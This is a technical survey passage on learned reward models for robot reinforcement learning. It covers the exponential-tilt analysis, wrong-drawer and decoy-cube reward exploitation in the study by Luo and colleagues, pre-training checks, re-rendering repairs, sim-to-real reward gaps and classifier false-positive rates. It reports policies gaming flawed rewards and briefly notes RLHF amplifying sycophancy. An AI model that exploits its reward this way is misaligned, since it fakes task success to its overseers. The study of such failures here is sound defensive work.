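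$$\sum_\tau \pi(\tau)\,r(\tau) \;-\; \beta \sum_\tau \pi(\tau)\log\frac{\pi(\tau)}{\pi_0(\tau)}.$$

The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two policies are the same. A large $\beta$ keeps the trained policy close to the starting policy.

At the best policy, shifting a little probability from one attempt to another must not change the total. The derivative $r(\tau) - \beta\log\frac{\pi(\tau)}{\pi_0(\tau)} - \beta$ must therefore have the same value for every attempt. Solving for $\pi$ gives

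$$\pi_\beta(\tau) = \frac{\pi_0(\tau)\,e^{r(\tau)/\beta}}{M},$$

where $M$ is the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over the starting policy's attempts. This is called an exponential tilt, because it multiplies the probability of each attempt by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward.

Adding up the attempts with a particular outcome $c$ gives its new share, $p_\beta(c) = p_0(c)\,M_c/M$, where $M_c$ is the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over those attempts alone. When $\beta$ is large, $e^{r/\beta}$ is approximately $1 + r/\beta$, so

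$$p_\beta(c) \approx p_0(c)\left[1 + \frac{\bar r_c - \bar r}{\beta}\right].$$

Here $\bar r_c$ is the outcome's mean reward and $\bar r$ is the mean over all attempts. Under weak optimization, an outcome therefore becomes more frequent exactly when its mean reward exceeds the overall mean.

For the starting policy in the drawer task, Robometer's mean score was 0.61 for wrong-object failures, 0.64 for successes and 0.32 overall. Both outcomes score far above the overall mean, so both should become more frequent. Given that overall mean, the other failures must average about 0.18. The next table illustrates the effect with $\beta = 1$ and every attempt given the mean score of its outcome.

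| Outcome | Share before | Mean score | Factor $e^r$ | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 17.2% | 0.64 | 1.90 | 23.1% |
| Wrong-object failure | 14.1% | 0.61 | 1.84 | 18.4% |
| Other failure | 68.8% | 0.18 | 1.20 | 58.5% |

Wrong-object failures still increase even though successes score slightly higher, because both replace other kinds of failure. When the reward is true completion, opening the upper drawer gets no reward by itself, so this effect disappears.

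Luo and colleagues repeated this calculation more fully with the scores of all 512 attempts, choosing $\beta$ so that the average score rose as much as it had in training. The calculation predicted that success would rise by 9.7 points and wrong-object failures by 7.2. In the eight Robometer runs, they rose by an average of 10.0 and 10.2 points. For the true completion, it predicted that wrong-object failures would fall by 2.5 points, but they rose by an average of 1.9. The formula can only change how often existing behaviours occur, whereas real training also creates new ones, so its predictions are more useful for the direction of a large change than for its size.

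The same rule applies to language models. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) studies models that agree with users' false beliefs after training on rewards learned from human preferences. Under weak optimization, agreement becomes more common if agreeing answers have a higher mean reward than answers that correct the user. The paper also shows that under strong optimization, rare answers with very high rewards can reverse this effect, so a low mean reward does not guarantee that a bad behaviour stays rare.

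Strong optimization can also lower the success rate. In a smaller experiment, Luo and colleagues froze the denoising network and trained only the choice among 24 fixed noise sequences. DSRL works similarly but has a larger choice of noise. In two drawer runs with Robometer, the policy concentrated on the highest-scoring sequences. In one run, wrong-object failures rose from 8 to 54 of 64 attempts and successes fell from 12 to 4. In the other, wrong-object failures rose from 14 to 53 and successes fell from 10 to 4. Someone tracking only the success rate would have noticed the problem in both runs.

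However, wrong-object failures don't always increase. In the smaller experiment, they clearly increased in 11 of the 29 combinations of task, reward, training run and decoy colour.

### Predictions for three arrangements of cubes

The formula uses only the starting policy's attempts, so it can be tested before training. Luo and colleagues did this with a second simulated task, in which the robot had to place a bright red cube on a wooden block. Another cube, the decoy, was either blue or a slightly different red. If the robot stacked the decoy and not the target, the attempt counted as a wrong-object failure.

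The starting policy mostly chose a cube by its position. When Luo and colleagues swapped the target and a near-red decoy, the share of stacks that used the cube in the first position changed only from 74% to 78% in one scene and from 17% to 23% in another. If the policy's preferred position changes, decoy stacks therefore replace target stacks, or the reverse. In this task, the rule has to compare the mean score of decoy stacks with that of target stacks, not with the mean score of all attempts.

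Robometer gave higher scores to stacks that used the cube in the second position, whether that cube was the target or the near-red decoy. Luo and colleagues therefore predicted that wrong-object stacks would increase when the near-red decoy was in the second position but not when the target was there.

In the third arrangement, the target was in the first position and the decoy was near-red in some attempts and blue in others. Stacks of the blue decoy in the second position scored only 0.17 on average. The policy used the same position preference for both colours, so these low scores should push it toward the first position, where the target was.

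| Target position and decoy colour | Mean score, target stacks | Mean score, decoy stacks | Prediction for wrong-object stacks | Wrong-object stacks before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, near-red | 0.55 | 0.67 | increase | 20% → 69% |
| Second, near-red | 0.73 | 0.52 | no increase | 18% → 0% |
| First, near-red or blue | 0.67 | about 0.45 | no increase | 18% → 0% |

All three predictions were correct. In the first arrangement, training on the true outcome eliminated wrong-object stacks, so the increase in those stacks came from Robometer's scores. In the other two arrangements, Robometer worked well as a reward, raising success to 88% and 84%.

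Comparing decoy stacks with all attempts would have given two false alarms, because the mean score over all attempts was 0.34 in the second arrangement and 0.30 in the third, lower than the mean for decoy stacks in both. To avoid these false alarms, one has to know which behaviours the policy trades against each other. Luo and colleagues learned this by swapping the cubes and studying the results. Someone with a new task would have to do similar work or accept more false alarms.

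### A check before training

Luo and colleagues turn the rule into a check with four steps:

1. Run the starting policy on the test conditions.
2. Label each attempt as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure.
3. Score every attempt with the reward model.
4. Reject the reward if wrong-object failures have a higher mean score than the attempts they compete with.

The check takes 120 to 512 attempts, compared with 5,040 for a training run. A program can label the attempts in simulation, and a person can label those on a real robot by watching the videos, which is manageable for a few hundred attempts.

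Luo and colleagues applied the check to nine experiments with full fine-tuning, including the three cube arrangements. The table shows the other six. They tested the re-rendered reward in the last two rows as a repair after finding the problem.

| Experiment | Mean score, wrong-object failures | Comparison mean | Prediction | Wrong-object failures before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawer, Robometer | 0.61 | 0.32 | increase | 14% → 25% |
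| Drawer, RoboReward 8B | 0.95 | 0.79 | increase | 14% → 26% |
| Drawer, Robometer's recipe | 0.70 | 0.63 | increase | 14% → 25% |
| Drawer, second starting policy, Robometer | 0.70 | 0.34 | increase | 17% → 20% |
| Drawer, re-rendered Robometer | 0.19 | 0.27 | no increase | 14% → 16% |
| Cubes, re-rendered Robometer | 0.01 | 0.55 | no increase | 20% → 0% |

The check was right in all nine experiments, if an increase means an increase beyond what the true reward produces. Luo and colleagues made all the predictions before training except those in the first and fourth rows. The results are encouraging, but the nine tests aren't independent, since four use the same 512 drawer attempts. The size of the score gap is also a poor guide to the size of the increase. The recipe had the smallest gap of the four rejected drawer rewards, but it raised wrong-object failures about as much as Robometer's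 success score did.

If the check rejects a reward, making smaller changes to the policy doesn't solve the problem. With the second starting policy, wrong-object failures rose at every checkpoint as the policy moved further from where it started. After 10 rounds, success was up by 1.1 points and wrong-object failures were up by 0.7. After 40 rounds, success was up by 8.4 points and wrong-object failures were up by 3.8. Stopping early would have avoided some of the failures but given up most of the benefit.

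### Putting the other objects back

The repair removes the reward the robot gets for moving an object that the instruction doesn't mention. After each simulated attempt, a program restores the simulator's state at each of the eight frames, puts the unmentioned objects back where they started and renders the images again. The robot and the objects named in the instruction stay where they were in that frame. Robometer then scores the new images with the original instruction.

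If the robot has opened the upper drawer, the new images show that drawer in its original position and the middle drawer still shut. The mean score for wrong-object failures fell from 0.61 to 0.19, while the mean for successes fell only from 0.64 to 0.61.

Training on the re-rendered reward raised success on the drawer task by 14.1 points and wrong-object failures by 1.9 points, almost the same as training on the true completion. In the arrangement of cubes where Robometer had failed, success rose from 19% to 82%, and no wrong-object stacks remained. Luo and colleagues also ran the three drawer policies on the Franka arm, again without training there. Wrong-object failures occurred in 10.8% of 120 trials, compared with 24.2% for the original Robometer policies, and success rates were about the same. These trials were run after the Robometer trials, not interleaved with them in random order.

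Rendering the images a second time without moving anything back did not help, so the repair's improvement comes from resetting the objects. A simpler rule, which gave no reward if any unmentioned object had moved more than 1 mm, reduced the policy's successes from 88 to 25 of 512 attempts. In 85 of the starting policy's 88 successes, another drawer had moved more than 1 mm, so the rule rejected them.

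The repair has a drawback in tasks where other objects matter, because Robometer receives no information about what happened to them. A robot that knocks over a glass on its way to the drawer could still earn full reward. This caused no obvious trouble in the drawer task, where the share of attempts that opened the upper drawer rose by about 5 points with both the re-rendered reward and the true completion.

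It also requires a simulator that can restore and re-render every frame. On a real robot, somebody would have to edit the objects out of the video convincingly or use a different repair. Luo and colleagues tested a repair that doesn't need re-rendering, a small success classifier for the drawer task trained on 384 labelled attempts. Some came from policies already trained on a learned reward, so they included the kind of failure that such training produces. With the second starting policy, training on this classifier alone raised success by 15.8 points without increasing wrong-object failures. Multiplying the classifier's output by Robometer's score gave no further improvement.

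A few hundred relevant labels were thus more useful on this task than Robometer's million recordings. But the simulator supplied the labels, and the classifier covers only one task.

### How far the results extend

The full fine-tuning experiments all come from one group and cover only two tasks, with three to eight runs for most comparisons. Both tasks also make the policy unusually likely to act on the wrong object. The upper drawer is already partly open, and half of the demonstrations used to train the cube-stacking policy showed the robot stacking the decoy. The increases may be much smaller for a policy that rarely confuses objects before fine-tuning, because the formula multiplies an outcome's existing share.

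The objects in both tasks are also easy to confuse. The drawers differ mainly in position, and the near-red cube differs only slightly in colour from the target. Robometer gave much lower scores to stacks of the blue cube. *Robometer* even reports that training a robot to move a bowl on a cluttered table taught the policy to avoid moving the wrong object. The two results are compatible if Robometer can tell a bowl from other objects but not one drawer from another.

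The check also requires people to name the failure in advance. *Robot Critics that Sweat the Small Stuff* (2026) points out that people typically understand how a policy fails only after watching several of its attempts. They could watch the attempts from the check's first step before deciding on the categories, but could still easily miss a rare failure. If 5 of the 352 other failures had blocked the camera and scored 0.9, for example, they would raise that group's average by only about 0.01. The check would not detect them, although training would favour them more than the average success. Looking at the highest-scoring failures individually would be more likely to reveal them, much as Singh and colleagues had a person look at the highest-scoring images.

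Even this can't reveal a failure that the starting policy never produces. Under the tilt formula, the probability of such a failure stays at zero however long training continues, but a real policy can learn to produce it.

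## When a learned reward meets a new scene, body or simulator

A learned reward often has to work outside the setting where it was learned. A lab may move the camera, replace the arm, or use a reward learned from real video to train in a simulator. Even moving the cup may have spoiled the cost function that guided cost learning produced for pouring. Larger changes fall into three kinds, and each requires something different of the reward.

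### Appearance, body and dynamics

A new lamp, a different camera angle or a switch to simulated images can change how a situation looks without changing the situation itself. The reward remains valid only if the same situation still gets the same score. If evening light lowers every score by 0.2, the best policy stays the same as long as all attempts have the same length. But a program that ends an attempt once the score exceeds 0.6 would miss a success that used to score 0.7.

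When the body changes, a gripper replaces a human hand, or one arm replaces another. The score then has to depend on what happened to the mug, regardless of what moved it. If the score also rewards progress, the new body has to go through similar stages. A person can lift the mug over a bowl, but an arm that can only push has to go around it, which moves the mug away from the coaster for a while. A progress reward learned from the person may penalize this detour.

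When the dynamics change, for example because the mug is heavier or a motor has worn out, the same action leads to a different outcome. The reward remains valid if it depends on the outcome and not on the commands that used to produce it.

These changes usually occur together. Going from a simulator to a real arm changes both appearance and dynamics, and going from human video to a robot also changes the body.

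### Reward gaps and policy gaps

When a robot does worse in a new setting, the cause may be the learned reward or the policy. A reward gap means that the reward scores outcomes wrongly in that setting. In a policy gap, the reward still scores outcomes correctly, but the policy no longer achieves the desired one.

Yu, Huey and colleagues (2026), in *Support-Constrained RL Enables Real-World Policy Improvement without Real-World Experience*, illustrate a policy gap with an arm that has to reach a light bulb past a barrier that the simulator leaves out. A policy trained in the simulator without restrictions moves straight toward the bulb, so the real arm hits the barrier. A better reward would not help, because reaching the bulb is the right goal in both the simulator and the real world. Their method trains in simulation but keeps the policy close to movements that a policy trained on real data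 already produces. On eight tasks with a multi-fingered hand, it raised real-world success from 37.8% to 89.9%. People defined the success condition by hand, so the improvement is in the policy, not the reward.

Appearance can also cause a policy gap. *SimRetract* (2026) trained a robot on simulated demonstrations to take over a surgical retractor from a surgeon. Removing the mask that picks out the instrument in the image lowered grasp success from 94% to 88% in simulation, but from 90% to 22% on the real robot. This system has no learned reward, but an image-based reward model could be just as sensitive to appearance, and a test in simulation could also miss most of the problem.

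The design of an experiment determines which gap it can detect.

| Experiment | Reward gap | Policy gap |
|---|---|---|
| Train in simulation, then count successes on the robot | not detected, because nothing computes the reward on the robot | detected |
| Score recorded attempts from the new setting and compare with an independent success measure | detected | not detected |
| Train a new policy in the new setting on the frozen reward, and another on the true reward | detected, if the policy has no other reward | not detected, because both policies learn in the new setting |
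| Compare the total learned reward in simulation and on the robot | mixed with the policy gap | mixed with the reward gap |

*The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025), a survey of transfer from simulation to real robots, lists total reward as one measure of how well a policy has transferred, but notes that its meaning depends on rewards being consistent across the two settings. If the total falls from 40 in simulation to 25 on the robot, the policy may be performing worse, or the reward model may be giving real images lower scores.

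### A corridor with a reversed motor

A made-up corridor of five cells illustrates the argument about dynamics. The robot can press "left" or "right", and pressing toward a wall leaves it where it is. Each step in cell 5 earns a true reward of 1. The demonstrator always presses "right".

With a discount factor of 0.9, the value $V$ of being in cell 5 is $1/(1-0.9) = 10$, and each cell further away is worth 0.9 times as much. Suppose that inverse reinforcement learning recovers a reward that depends on the cell $s$ and the action $a$,

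$$\hat r(s,a) = r(s) + \gamma V(\text{next cell}) - V(s).$$

This is the true reward plus potential shaping, so it leads to the same behaviour in this corridor.

| Cell | Value $V$ | $\hat r$ for "right" | $\hat r$ for "left" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.56 | 0 | −0.66 |
| 2 | 7.29 | 0 | −1.39 |
| 3 | 8.10 | 0 | −1.54 |
| 4 | 9.00 | 0 | −1.71 |
| 5 | 10.00 | 0 | −0.90 |

Now somebody reverses the motor, so that "right" moves the robot left. The frozen reward is still 0 for "right" and negative for "left". A robot that retrains on it from cell 3 learns to press "right", arrives in cell 1 and keeps pushing against the wall, while getting the highest possible learned reward. If the learned reward instead depends on the state and is 1 for being in cell 5, the old policy also fails at first, but only the policy needs to change, and retraining teaches the robot to press "left".

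The table goes wrong because its entries depend on which cell the robot would reach next with the old motor. Fu and colleagues show in their paper on adversarial inverse reinforcement learning that an unrestricted reward on states and actions tends to have the same kind of dependence. At the optimum it equals the advantage, which measures how much worse an action is than what the demonstrator's policy would achieve on average. Such a reward mostly teaches the robot to copy the demonstrator's actions.

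They prove that a reward on states alone avoids this problem under three conditions:

1. The true reward depends only on the state.
2. The learned reward also depends only on the state, and it explains the demonstrator's behaviour exactly under the training dynamics.
3. Every pair of states is linked, directly or through a chain of links. Two states are directly linked if the robot can reach either of them in one step from some common state.

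The learned reward then equals the true one plus a constant, so it leads to the right policy under any dynamics.

The corridor meets the third condition. Cell 2 leads to cells 1 and 3, cell 3 leads to cells 2 and 4, and so on. At the wall, the robot can either stay in cell 1 or move to cell 2, and this choice connects the odd cells with the even ones. A ring of four cells in which the robot must move at every step does not meet the condition, because the robot alternates between odd and even cells whatever it does. The learned reward could therefore include a bonus for odd cells without affecting the robot's behaviour. If a new motor allowed the robot to stand still, it could stop on an odd cell and collect the bonus at every step.

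The paper also states a converse, that a reward valid under all dynamics must depend only on the state. This seems too strong. Suppose the program keeps the values $V$ from the table but computes the shaping from the cell the robot actually reaches. With the reversed motor, pressing "right" in cell 3 leads to cell 2 and earns $0.9 \times 7.29 - 8.10 = -1.54$, while pressing "left" earns 0, so the reward still favors the correct action. A learned reward of this form is still risky, for the reason Skalse and colleagues gave, because the demonstrations contain no case in which "right" led to the left and so do not determine the reward for that move.

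### Testing the argument in simulation

To learn a state-only reward, Fu and colleagues split the network's output into two parts:

$$f(s,a,s') = g(s) + \gamma h(s') - h(s).$$

The function $h$ can represent the shaping, and only $g$ is used as the reward in a new environment. If the dynamics are deterministic and the true reward depends only on the state, the ideal $g$ equals the true reward plus a constant.

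They froze the learned rewards and used them to train new policies in changed environments. In a small maze, they moved the opening in the wall from one side to the other. Policies consistently reached the goal only when the learned reward depended on state alone. Rewards that could also depend on actions encouraged the old path, which was now blocked. In a harder test, they learned a reward from a simulated four-legged ant running forward, then used it to train an ant with two legs shrunk and disabled. With the state-only reward, the disabled ant learned to turn and crawl on its hind legs, scoring 130.3 on average over five runs. Training on the true reward gave 315.5, and reusing a policy that imitated the original ant gave −58.8.

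The reward therefore carried over, but far from perfectly. Restricting a reward to states also doesn't help if the reward was poor to begin with. The adversarial version of guided cost learning scored −43.4 on the disabled ant even with this restriction. The restriction can also lower scores when nothing changes. On a simulated running robot in its original environment, the state-only version scored 892, while the unrestricted one scored 1,840.

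A success classifier that sees only an image, like the plain one for the mug, cannot directly reward a motor command, so reversing a motor does not change its score for any given image. But new dynamics may take the robot into situations the classifier never trained on. The arm also appears in the image, so a different arm may change the score.

### From human hands to robot arms

Alakuijala, Dulac-Arnold and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Reward Functions for Robotic Manipulation by Observing Humans*, trained a reward on about 220,000 short clips of people handling everyday objects, then used it to train simulated arms. As in the valve experiment of Hartikainen and colleagues, the reward is the negative of a learned distance to a picture of the goal. One version of the network predicts how many frames separate two images from the same clip. Another maps images to points, placing frames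 close together if they are within 0.2 seconds of each other and far apart otherwise.

They argue that the distances need not carry over exactly. If a robot takes twice as long as a person, every prediction will be wrong, but the predictions can still rank situations correctly, which is enough to choose the best move. This works only if the robot and the person pass through the same stages, which is not the case for the arm that has to push a mug around a bowl.

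In most runs, the robot received the learned reward and, when it completed the task, a true reward of 1 from the simulator. With the true reward alone, it needed 10 times as many samples to do equally well at pushing a puck, and more than 18 times as many at opening a drawer.

Without the true reward, the pushing policy moved the arm to its position in the goal picture and ignored the puck. Alakuijala and colleagues explain that the arm's position predicts elapsed time especially well, so the learned distance can depend too much on it. Opening the drawer had a similar problem until they split the task in two with an intermediate goal picture. Although the reward contained no actions, it still measured what the body did instead of what happened to the object. The learned reward was enough by itself for the easier task of closing a drawer.

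Accuracy on human video did not predict how well the robot policy would perform. They built both versions of the distance with different image networks and measured how well each ordered the frames of unseen human clips. In both versions, the network that trained the better robot policy ordered the frames less accurately, with a rank correlation of 0.67 against 0.71 in one version and 0.62 against 0.66 in the other.

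Kumar, Zamora and colleagues (2022), in *Graph Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Diverse Videos*, deliberately keep appearance out of the reward. A detector draws a box around each object, and the network receives only the corners of the boxes and the distances between their centres. Training aligns videos of the same task so that matching stages get similar outputs. If $\psi(o)$ is the output for the current boxes and $g$ represents the final frames of the videos, the reward is

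$$r(o) = -\frac{1}{c}\,\lVert \psi(o) - g\rVert^2,$$

where $c$ is a scaling factor. Colour and lighting can affect this reward only if they confuse the detector.

One of their experiments nearly separates the effect of changing the body from the effect of changing the scene's appearance. In a two-dimensional simulation, a gripper or a stick of one of three lengths must sweep blocks into a goal area. They learned a reward from three of these bodies and used it to train the fourth. When the blocks looked the same as before, the box-based reward did about as well as XIRL, an earlier method that learns from whole images. When the blocks' colours, shapes and sizes also changed, the box-based reward led to 58% success with the gripper and 99% with the longest stick, compared with 35% and 56% for XIRL.

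The new body therefore degraded the image-based reward less than the new blocks did. However, real hands and grippers differ from each other much more than these shapes do. Blocks of other shapes and sizes may also move differently, so the test may have changed more than appearance.

Kumar and colleagues then learned a reward from real human videos, between 162 and 256 per task, and used it as the only reward for training a simulated xArm, a seven-jointed robot arm. The robot succeeded at a pushing task 83% of the time with this reward, compared with 51% with a hand-written distance reward and 19% with XIRL. In the episodes they examined, XIRL gave low rewards even to successful pushes, a reward gap consisting of false negatives.

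### From real video to simulated arms

A reward model trained on real video can also be tested in a simulator. In *Video-Language Critic*, Alakuijala, McLean and colleagues (2024) trained a reward model on 698,000 episodes of real robots from Open X-Embodiment. They then used it to train policies on 25 tasks from Meta-World, a set of simulated tasks for a Sawyer arm. Only 0.33% of the reward model's training videos showed a Sawyer.

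The policies received exact object positions and only the reward model used images, so the change in appearance could harm the policies only through the reward. The table gives success rates at the point in training when a policy trained with a hand-written reward solves each task.

| Reward | 12 easier tasks | 13 harder tasks | All 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True success signal only | 53% | 62% | 58% |
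| Also a model trained on real robots | 54% | 72% | 63% |
| Also a model trained on Meta-World video | 65% | 91% | 78% |

The model trained on real robots added 5 points, a quarter of what the Meta-World model added. Each overall figure is uncertain by 3 or 4 points, so that improvement could be partly due to chance. Visual appearance is only one possible reason for the difference between the models, because the Meta-World model had also been trained on these same tasks and on 1,600 failures.

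The true success signal counted 50 times as much as the learned reward. A false positive from the model could push the policy toward the wrong behavior, but a real success would soon outweigh it. The results show only that a reward learned from other robots can guide exploration when a true success signal defines the task.

Another test in the same paper better isolates the effect of appearance. The researchers darkened the simulated images and added noise, but kept the arm, the dynamics and the policy's input the same. Training was unaffected on four of six tasks and somewhat affected on the other two. The reward again included the true success signal, so the test shows only how much less the model's guidance helped.

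### What demonstrations from the new scene add

*ReWiND* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) measured a reward gap more directly by scoring stored attempts. Its model predicts progress from video and an instruction. The researchers trained it on about 356,000 episodes from Open X-Embodiment and on five demonstrations for each of 20 tasks in Meta-World, the target scene. They also rewound videos to create artificial failures, a method later used for Robometer.

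The test used 17 other tasks in the same simulator. For each task, Zhang and colleagues took two failures, two near successes and two successes from policies at different stages of training, and measured how well the model ranked the three groups. They also measured how consistently its scores rose over time in successful demonstrations. Both measures are rank correlations, where 1 is the best possible value.

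| Training data for the reward model | Following progress in successes | Ranking failures, near successes and successes |
|---|---|---|
| Open X-Embodiment and the target scene | 0.79 | 0.82 |
| Target scene only | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| Open X-Embodiment only | 0.77 | 0.18 |

Without demonstrations from the target scene, the model followed successful attempts almost as well as before but could hardly distinguish them from failures, much like the version of Robometer trained on progress labels alone. Adding 100 demonstrations of other tasks in the same scene was enough to fix this. But these demonstrations introduced the scene, the arm and its movements together, so the improvement can't be attributed to any one of them.

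Zhang and colleagues also trained a pair of small real arms, again with five demonstrations per task from the target scene for the reward model. An hour of training raised the average success rate on five tasks from 12% to 68%, including tasks with new clutter, new positions and unfamiliar wording. They compared this with the Video-Language Critic reward, which they had trained on demonstrations from the same scene. That reward had reached about 40% in simulation, compared with 79% for their own reward, but on the real arms it raised success only from 8% to 10%.

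During this training, a person judged success, added a bonus for it and then ended the attempt, so the result doesn't show whether the model alone could have detected when the robot had finished. In a separate example, the model gave a low score to a successful demonstration in which the two arms passed a sponge between them and scrubbed a plate. Zhang and colleagues suspect the lack of two-armed robots in Open X-Embodiment, the partly hidden sponge and the camera angle. Both body and appearance are possible causes, and one example isn't enough to separate their effects.

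### From a simulator to a real arm

Kumar and colleagues ran their xArm policies on a real arm without further training. The table gives success rates over 15 trials per method and task.

| Task | XIRL | Hand-written reward | Box-based reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a marker | 26% | 93% | 86% |
| Pushing a cube | 27% | 47% | 60% |
| Putting a peg in a box | 6% | 60% | 53% |

The robot trials test only the finished policies, because the learned reward was never used to score a real arm. According to an appendix, the training program computed the boxes from object positions supplied by the simulator. For pushing, success with the box-based reward fell from 83% in simulation to 60% on the robot, and this drop reflects how well the policy transferred. On the robot, the policy trained with the box-based reward succeeded at pushing nine times, compared with seven for the policy trained with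 the hand-written reward.

To train on the real arm, the program would need a detector to find the objects in camera images, and the detector's mistakes would cause errors in the reward. Once a robot has the object positions, they seem to carry over well from simulation. *Object-Centric Residual RL for Zero-Shot Sim-to-Real VLA Enhancement* (2026) trained a policy in simulation on object positions and orientations to correct the movements of a larger, pretrained policy. Average success on five real tasks rose from 42% to 76%. The paper found that this input transferred best because it avoids the difference in appearance between simulated and real images, but it tested positions and orientations only as input to a policy, not to a reward.

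Direct measurements of the reward gap between simulation and reality are scarce. None of these experiments trains a success detector in simulation and then uses it on a robot, or scores matching simulated and real attempts with the same reward model. Benchmarks on unseen robots can reveal a reward gap but lack the matching simulated attempts that would help explain it. One could record a real attempt, reproduce the positions of the arm and objects in a simulator, and render a second video from the same camera angle. Both videos would show the same movement and outcome, so any difference in score would come from appearance.

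In the closest existing comparison, the drawer study by Luo and colleagues, Robometer scored successes much lower on the real arm than in simulation but scored wrong-drawer attempts about the same in both. This is weak evidence, because the real attempts were few and not matched to simulated ones. But if the difference is genuine, training directly on the arm would favour the wrong drawer more strongly than training in the simulator did.

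## Safeguards before, during and after training

A lab often can't measure in advance how well a learned reward will work on its own robot, so it has to expect errors and limit the damage they do. The main systems do this in different ways.

| System | Source of negatives | Reward updated during training? | What people do | Known failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guided cost learning | The policy's own attempts | Yes | Give 20 to 30 demonstrations | Pouring success of 34% with the frozen cost, against 84.7% |
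| Classifier trained once | Images collected beforehand | No | Label images | 0% on all three real tasks |
| VICE | The policy's own behaviour | Yes | Supply many success examples | Real successes count as failures once they become common |
| VICE-RAQ | All stored attempts | Yes | Supply 80 images, answer 25 to 75 questions | None reported, though a mistaken "yes" could create a false positive |
| HIL-SERL | Frames from remote-controlled attempts | No | Demonstrate, watch, take over | No exploitation reported |
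| PAKT | Recorded failures, including near misses | No | Demonstrate, watch, take over | No exploitation reported |
| RoboReward | Relabelled and shortened successes, some natural failures | No | Write an instruction, reset the scene | High scores for the wrong object |
| Robometer | Mismatched and rewound videos, failed recordings | No | Write an instruction, reset the scene | High scores for the wrong drawer |

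Two of the five frozen rewards, those in HIL-SERL and PAKT, were used with a person who could take over the arm, and no exploitation has been reported for either. The other three all have documented failures. The tasks differ, and researchers looked much harder for exploitation in some cases than in others, so this isn't a controlled comparison. It does suggest that a frozen reward needs other safeguards when no one is there to intervene.

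### Negatives that look like success

A classifier can get excellent test results without any real failures in its training data. Bigenlight's *HIL-SERL offline prep bundle*, published on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, includes a success classifier for a robot arm that must put the correct banana in a pot. All 51 recordings were successes, so the developer labelled the first 55% of each recording as failure and the last 15%, once the gripper had reopened, as success. On five held-out recordings, the classifier classified 99.49% of frames correctly.

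Every negative in this set shows an arm that hasn't finished the task. No image shows the wrong object in the pot, for example, so the classifier may have learned only to detect a full pot and an open gripper. The developer expects the classifier to be overconfident about near misses and advises recording some real failures early in the robot's training.

It is better to record failures that look like successes beforehand. For this task, they might include a banana balanced on the rim, a banana behind the pot, and another object inside the pot. RLinf's guide recommends moving the arm slowly to collect more varied failures, and making small movements at the target to collect more varied successes. The guide's ratio is two or three failure frames for every success frame.

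The evidence that training on near misses helps is mostly indirect. PAKT's classifiers and the small drawer classifier in *CriticHack* both trained on misleading failures and worked well, but neither was tested without those failures in its training data.

Hugging Face's *HIL-SERL Real Robot Training Workflow Guide*, written for its LeRobot library, treats the classifier as optional and suggests that a person could label successes by hand in the first round of training. The attempts in that round would include the policy's own mistakes, which the lab could then use as another source of negative examples. The guide also advises continuing to record after the task is done, because this gives the classifier more success frames.

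### Holding out whole episodes

Frames a tenth of a second apart are nearly identical. Splitting frames at random between training and test sets therefore leaves most test frames with a near copy in the training set, which makes the measured accuracy too high. Bigenlight avoided this by holding out whole episodes. RLinf's guide does the same for a reward model that takes short videos, but its keyboard-labelling script for real robots holds out 20% of individual frames.

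The script's example settings specify 50 success frames and 150 failure frames, so the test set contains about 30 failures. Even if these 30 frames are independent and the classifier labels them all correctly, the 95% confidence interval for its false-positive rate extends to 12%.

RLinf also has a test that needs no stored data, in which a person drives the robot by remote control while the classifier prints its success probability at every step. The guide recommends the test for checking accuracy and collecting more examples. The operator can also try to fool the classifier by holding the gripper in front of the camera or stopping just short of the goal. The test is sensible, but RLinf gives no figures on how many errors it finds.

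### From frames to episodes

A false-positive rate that looks small per frame can be large per episode. If a failed episode has $n$ frames and each has an independent probability $p$ of a false positive, the probability of at least one is

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

| False positives per frame | Failed 100-frame episodes with a false success |
|---|---|
| 1% | 63% |
| 0.1% | 10% |
| 0.01% | 1% |

One false positive is enough to do harm, because LeRobot by default ends the episode as soon as the classifier predicts success. The policy then gets the full reward, and there is no record of what the robot would have done next.

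Showing that a classifier's false-positive rate is low enough takes a lot of data. If a classifier makes no mistakes on 1,000 independent failure frames, its true rate could still be 0.37%, which would produce a false success in 31% of episodes. Showing that false successes occur in fewer than 1% of episodes would take about 37,000 such frames without an error. HIL-SERL typically uses about 1,000 failure frames in total.

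The calculation also assumes that frames are independent, which isn't true of real frames. Bigenlight's classifier made five false positives on 1,143 held-out failure frames, or 0.44%. If errors were independent, 35% of 100-frame episodes would contain a false success. But the held-out frames came from only five episodes, and the published counts don't show how the errors were distributed among them. The share of those episodes with a false success could be anywhere from one in five to all five. The counts also use a threshold of 0.5, although the developer recommends 0.7 on the robot.

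The simplest solution is to count false alarms per episode directly. For each failed test episode, one takes the highest score of any frame. Suppose ten failed episodes have these highest scores:

0.12, 0.20, 0.31, 0.35, 0.44, 0.52, 0.58, 0.66, 0.74, 0.93.

A threshold of 0.5 would produce five false successes, 0.7 two, and 0.85 one. The same check on successful episodes shows how many real successes each threshold would miss. Ten episodes are too few to choose a threshold reliably, but the method doesn't depend on how errors cluster within an episode.

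Hugging Face's guide sets the success threshold to 0.5 by default and 0.7 in an example, but gives no rule for choosing between them. PAKT uses 0.85. No threshold helps if failed attempts score higher than real successes, as wrong-drawer attempts often did with Robometer.

RLinf can also run the reward model only on the last frame of an episode. If each frame has an independent 1% error rate, this lowers the share of false successes from 63% to 1%. However, the robot then has to run until the time limit, and a policy that has learned to end in a misleading position still gets the reward.

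### Why consecutive frames help less than expected

Another common idea is to require several positive frames in a row. If each frame had an independent 1% chance of a false positive, three in a row would occur in about 0.01% of 100-frame episodes, compared with 63% for at least one false positive.

Now suppose errors come in bursts of ten frames, for example because the arm blocks the camera for a second. If 1% of frames are still false positives, there is one burst in every ten episodes. A single-frame rule then gives a false success in about 10% of episodes, and so does a rule that requires three frames in a row, because every burst is long enough to meet it.

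Training can make bursts of false positives longer. A policy that is rewarded for ten positive frames in a row can learn to hold a misleading position for ten frames. Requiring consecutive positive frames is therefore most useful against brief flickers in the classifier's output and against real but temporary events, such as the gripper lifting an object and then dropping it.

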